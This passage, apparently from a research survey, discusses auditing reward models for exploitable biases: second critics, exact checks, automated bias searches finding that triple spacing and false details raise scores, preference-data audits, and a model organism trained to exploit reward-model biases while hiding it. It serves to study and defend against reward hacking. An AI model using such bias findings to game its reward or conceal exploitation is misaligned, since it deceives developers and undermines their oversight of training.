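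A second critic needs a different base model as well as different preference data. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found that reward models trained on the same data, but from different base models, kept biases from those base models. A critic that shares the first critic's base model may therefore share its errors, even if its preference data are new. Critics can also disagree when there is no exploit. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) had ten reward models rank every possible one-token answer to a prompt, and the rankings were very different, even between models from the same developer.

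Developers also have to measure whether the second critic catches the first one's mistakes. *Chain-of-Models* (2026) selects a second AI judge by how differently it behaves from the first, how well it resists a given bias by itself, and how accurate the pair is on test cases. Kimi-K2.5 would have been chosen for all four biases studied if only the first two criteria had been used, but the pair's measured accuracy ruled it out.

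Where answers can be checked exactly, checking even a few can expose a large failure. In Zhou's self-play experiment, the judge accepted 94% of answers, but only 20% were correct. At 20% accuracy, the chance that a sample of ten contains five or fewer correct answers is more than 99%, compared with less than one in 6,000 if accuracy were 94%.

Exact checks can also give a warning before training starts. Zhou multiplies the share of answers that are wrong by the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts. For the 4-billion-parameter model, this was about $0.79 \times 0.65 = 0.51$, so roughly half of all its answers were wrong but accepted by the judge. A higher value was associated with a larger gap between approval and accuracy after training. Developers should keep some exact checks out of model selection too, because a system chosen repeatedly for passing them can come to exploit them.

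Aggregate statistics work because software can check far more outputs than people can read. In the earlier example, a harmless word becomes ten times as common, rising to 1 answer in 1,000. A reviewer who reads 100 new answers has a 9.5% chance of seeing it at least once. Software that checks 20,000 answers would find it in about 20, compared with about 2 at the old rate.

Testing 10,000 unrelated words at the 5% level would flag about 500 by chance. Dividing the 5% by the number of words, known as a Bonferroni correction, removes nearly all of these false alarms. With 20,000 answers and a well-measured old rate, the stricter test would still detect this tenfold increase about 98% of the time. A person then has to decide which of the real changes matter.

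### Searching a reward model for unexpected preferences

Recent audits examine the critic before anyone optimizes against it, so that reviewers know what to look for. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) measured suspected biases in five high-quality reward models. They found that problems with length, sycophancy and overconfidence persisted despite earlier work on them, and they also found biases related to particular models' styles and the order of answers.

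A test for known biases can't find a preference that nobody suspected. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, therefore had a language model read sampled answers with their rewards and suggest attributes that were more common in the high-scoring ones. They did not tell it that they were looking for flaws. Other models then rewrote answers to add or remove an attribute $A$ while changing as little else as possible. The strength of the preference is the average difference in reward:

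$$R(A) = \mathbb{E}\big[r(x, y_{\text{with } A}) - r(x, y_{\text{without } A})\big]$$

An attribute counts as a bias if $R(A)$ is positive but an AI judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, chooses the version without the attribute more often than the version with it. The search keeps the most promising attributes, generates variations of them and repeats the test.

The search produced 17 candidates for Skywork-V2-8B, which led the RewardBench 2 benchmark at the time, and 10 held up on new prompts. The strangest was that answers about politics scored higher with three spaces between words. The search started from a typo in one sampled answer, then moved to doubled words and then to extra spacing. The judge preferred the triple-spaced version only 3% of the time. Readers can see the extra spaces, but few would guess that they raise the score.

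Another candidate was an uncited quotation attributed to an official in answers about invented events. This led Wang and colleagues to test false details more generally. Adding false details raised the reward by 2.52 points, which corresponds to a 93% chance of winning, but the judge preferred the version with false details only 16% of the time.

Wang and colleagues planted known preferences in a reward model to see what the search might miss. The first step found a preference most reliably when only some of the sampled answers had the attribute it concerned. Developers should therefore include answers from the optimized system in the sample, because these may have attributes that the original system's answers never have. The search also needs a description of the attribute in words, which works for most text but not for a faint pattern spread over thousands of pixels. A bias in the critic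 may never matter in practice, because ordinary training might not produce the relevant attribute, such as triple spaces.

*RewardExplainer*, by He, Wu and colleagues (2026), trains a language model to explain why a reward model scored one answer above another. To test an explanation, software adds the supposed cause to the lower-scoring answer, which should raise its score, and removes it from the higher-scoring one, which should lower that score. Both edits changed the scores as predicted for 38% to 48% of the trained model's explanations, compared with 35% to 38% of GPT-4o's. If each edit moved the score up or down at random, both would match the prediction 25% of the time. More than half of the explanations therefore failed at least one test, although a poor edit can make a correct explanation fail.

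The method used 50 pairs of answers to identify six suspected biases, including padding and restating the user's own details. Reward models retrained to resist these biases scored 1 to 8.5 points higher on a reward-hacking benchmark. The same amount of ordinary preference data produced 60% to 71% of that improvement, so the audit's contribution was modest.

*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that when a reward model relies on several correlated features, removing one redirects optimization towards the others. Developers should therefore repeat the audit after fixing each bias.

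### Searching the preference data

An audit can start even earlier, with the human choices between pairs of answers that train the reward model. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) used a sparse autoencoder to find recurring differences between the answers in each pair. A language model described each difference in words, and a regression estimated how each difference affected people's choices, after accounting for answer length.

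In votes from Arena's language-model leaderboard, refusing a request lowered an answer's win rate by 31 percentage points, while headings, lists and bold text raised it by 19. Across all the datasets, the readable features captured about two thirds of what a trained reward model could predict beyond chance. The rest could include signals people don't recognize and legitimate qualities the features describe poorly.

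*UNMASK* (2026) searched the data in RewardBench 2 without starting from a list of suspected biases and again found effects of length, formatting and refusal wording. In the safety questions, apologetic refusals always appeared in the preferred answer. Refusing may well have been the right response to those questions, so people still have to judge whether a strong pattern is a shortcut or part of good behaviour.

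It is less clear that sparse autoencoders find problems better than simpler methods do. In the discussion of *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), a reader doubted that the approach works better than looking at what the model likes and trying to understand it. Wang and colleagues also had less success with autoencoders in early experiments than with their natural-language search. One advantage of Beigi and colleagues' method is that it needs only answers from before and after training, so it could work without access to the reward model.

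### Whether people can use the findings

Most of these audits use language models to judge the results, so there is little evidence about human users. Movva and colleagues asked three outside machine-learning researchers to assess 47 features that predicted people's choices. The researchers rated all 47 as interpretable and 41 as helpful.

Movva and colleagues also compared the features with reasons annotators wrote for their choices. Using a language model to check for matches, they found that 60% of these reasons matched at least one of the four features active in that pair, compared with 33% for four inactive features. This suggests that many features describe something people recognize in their own judgements.

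The findings were useful for repairing data. When Movva and colleagues relabelled the Arena examples in which people had voted against refusals, the safety score on RewardBench 2 rose by 37%, with no loss in overall performance. Wang and colleagues used human judgement at the end of their search to remove duplicates and preferences that people would not object to.

None of these tests measured whether reviewers who know an audit's findings catch more exploited outputs. A trial could give half the reviewers the list of suspected preferences and compare the two groups on the same sample. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) released a suitable test subject in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, a language model trained to exploit known reward-model biases while concealing that it does so. Knowing what to look for could raise $d$ considerably for signals that people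 can see but don't recognize.
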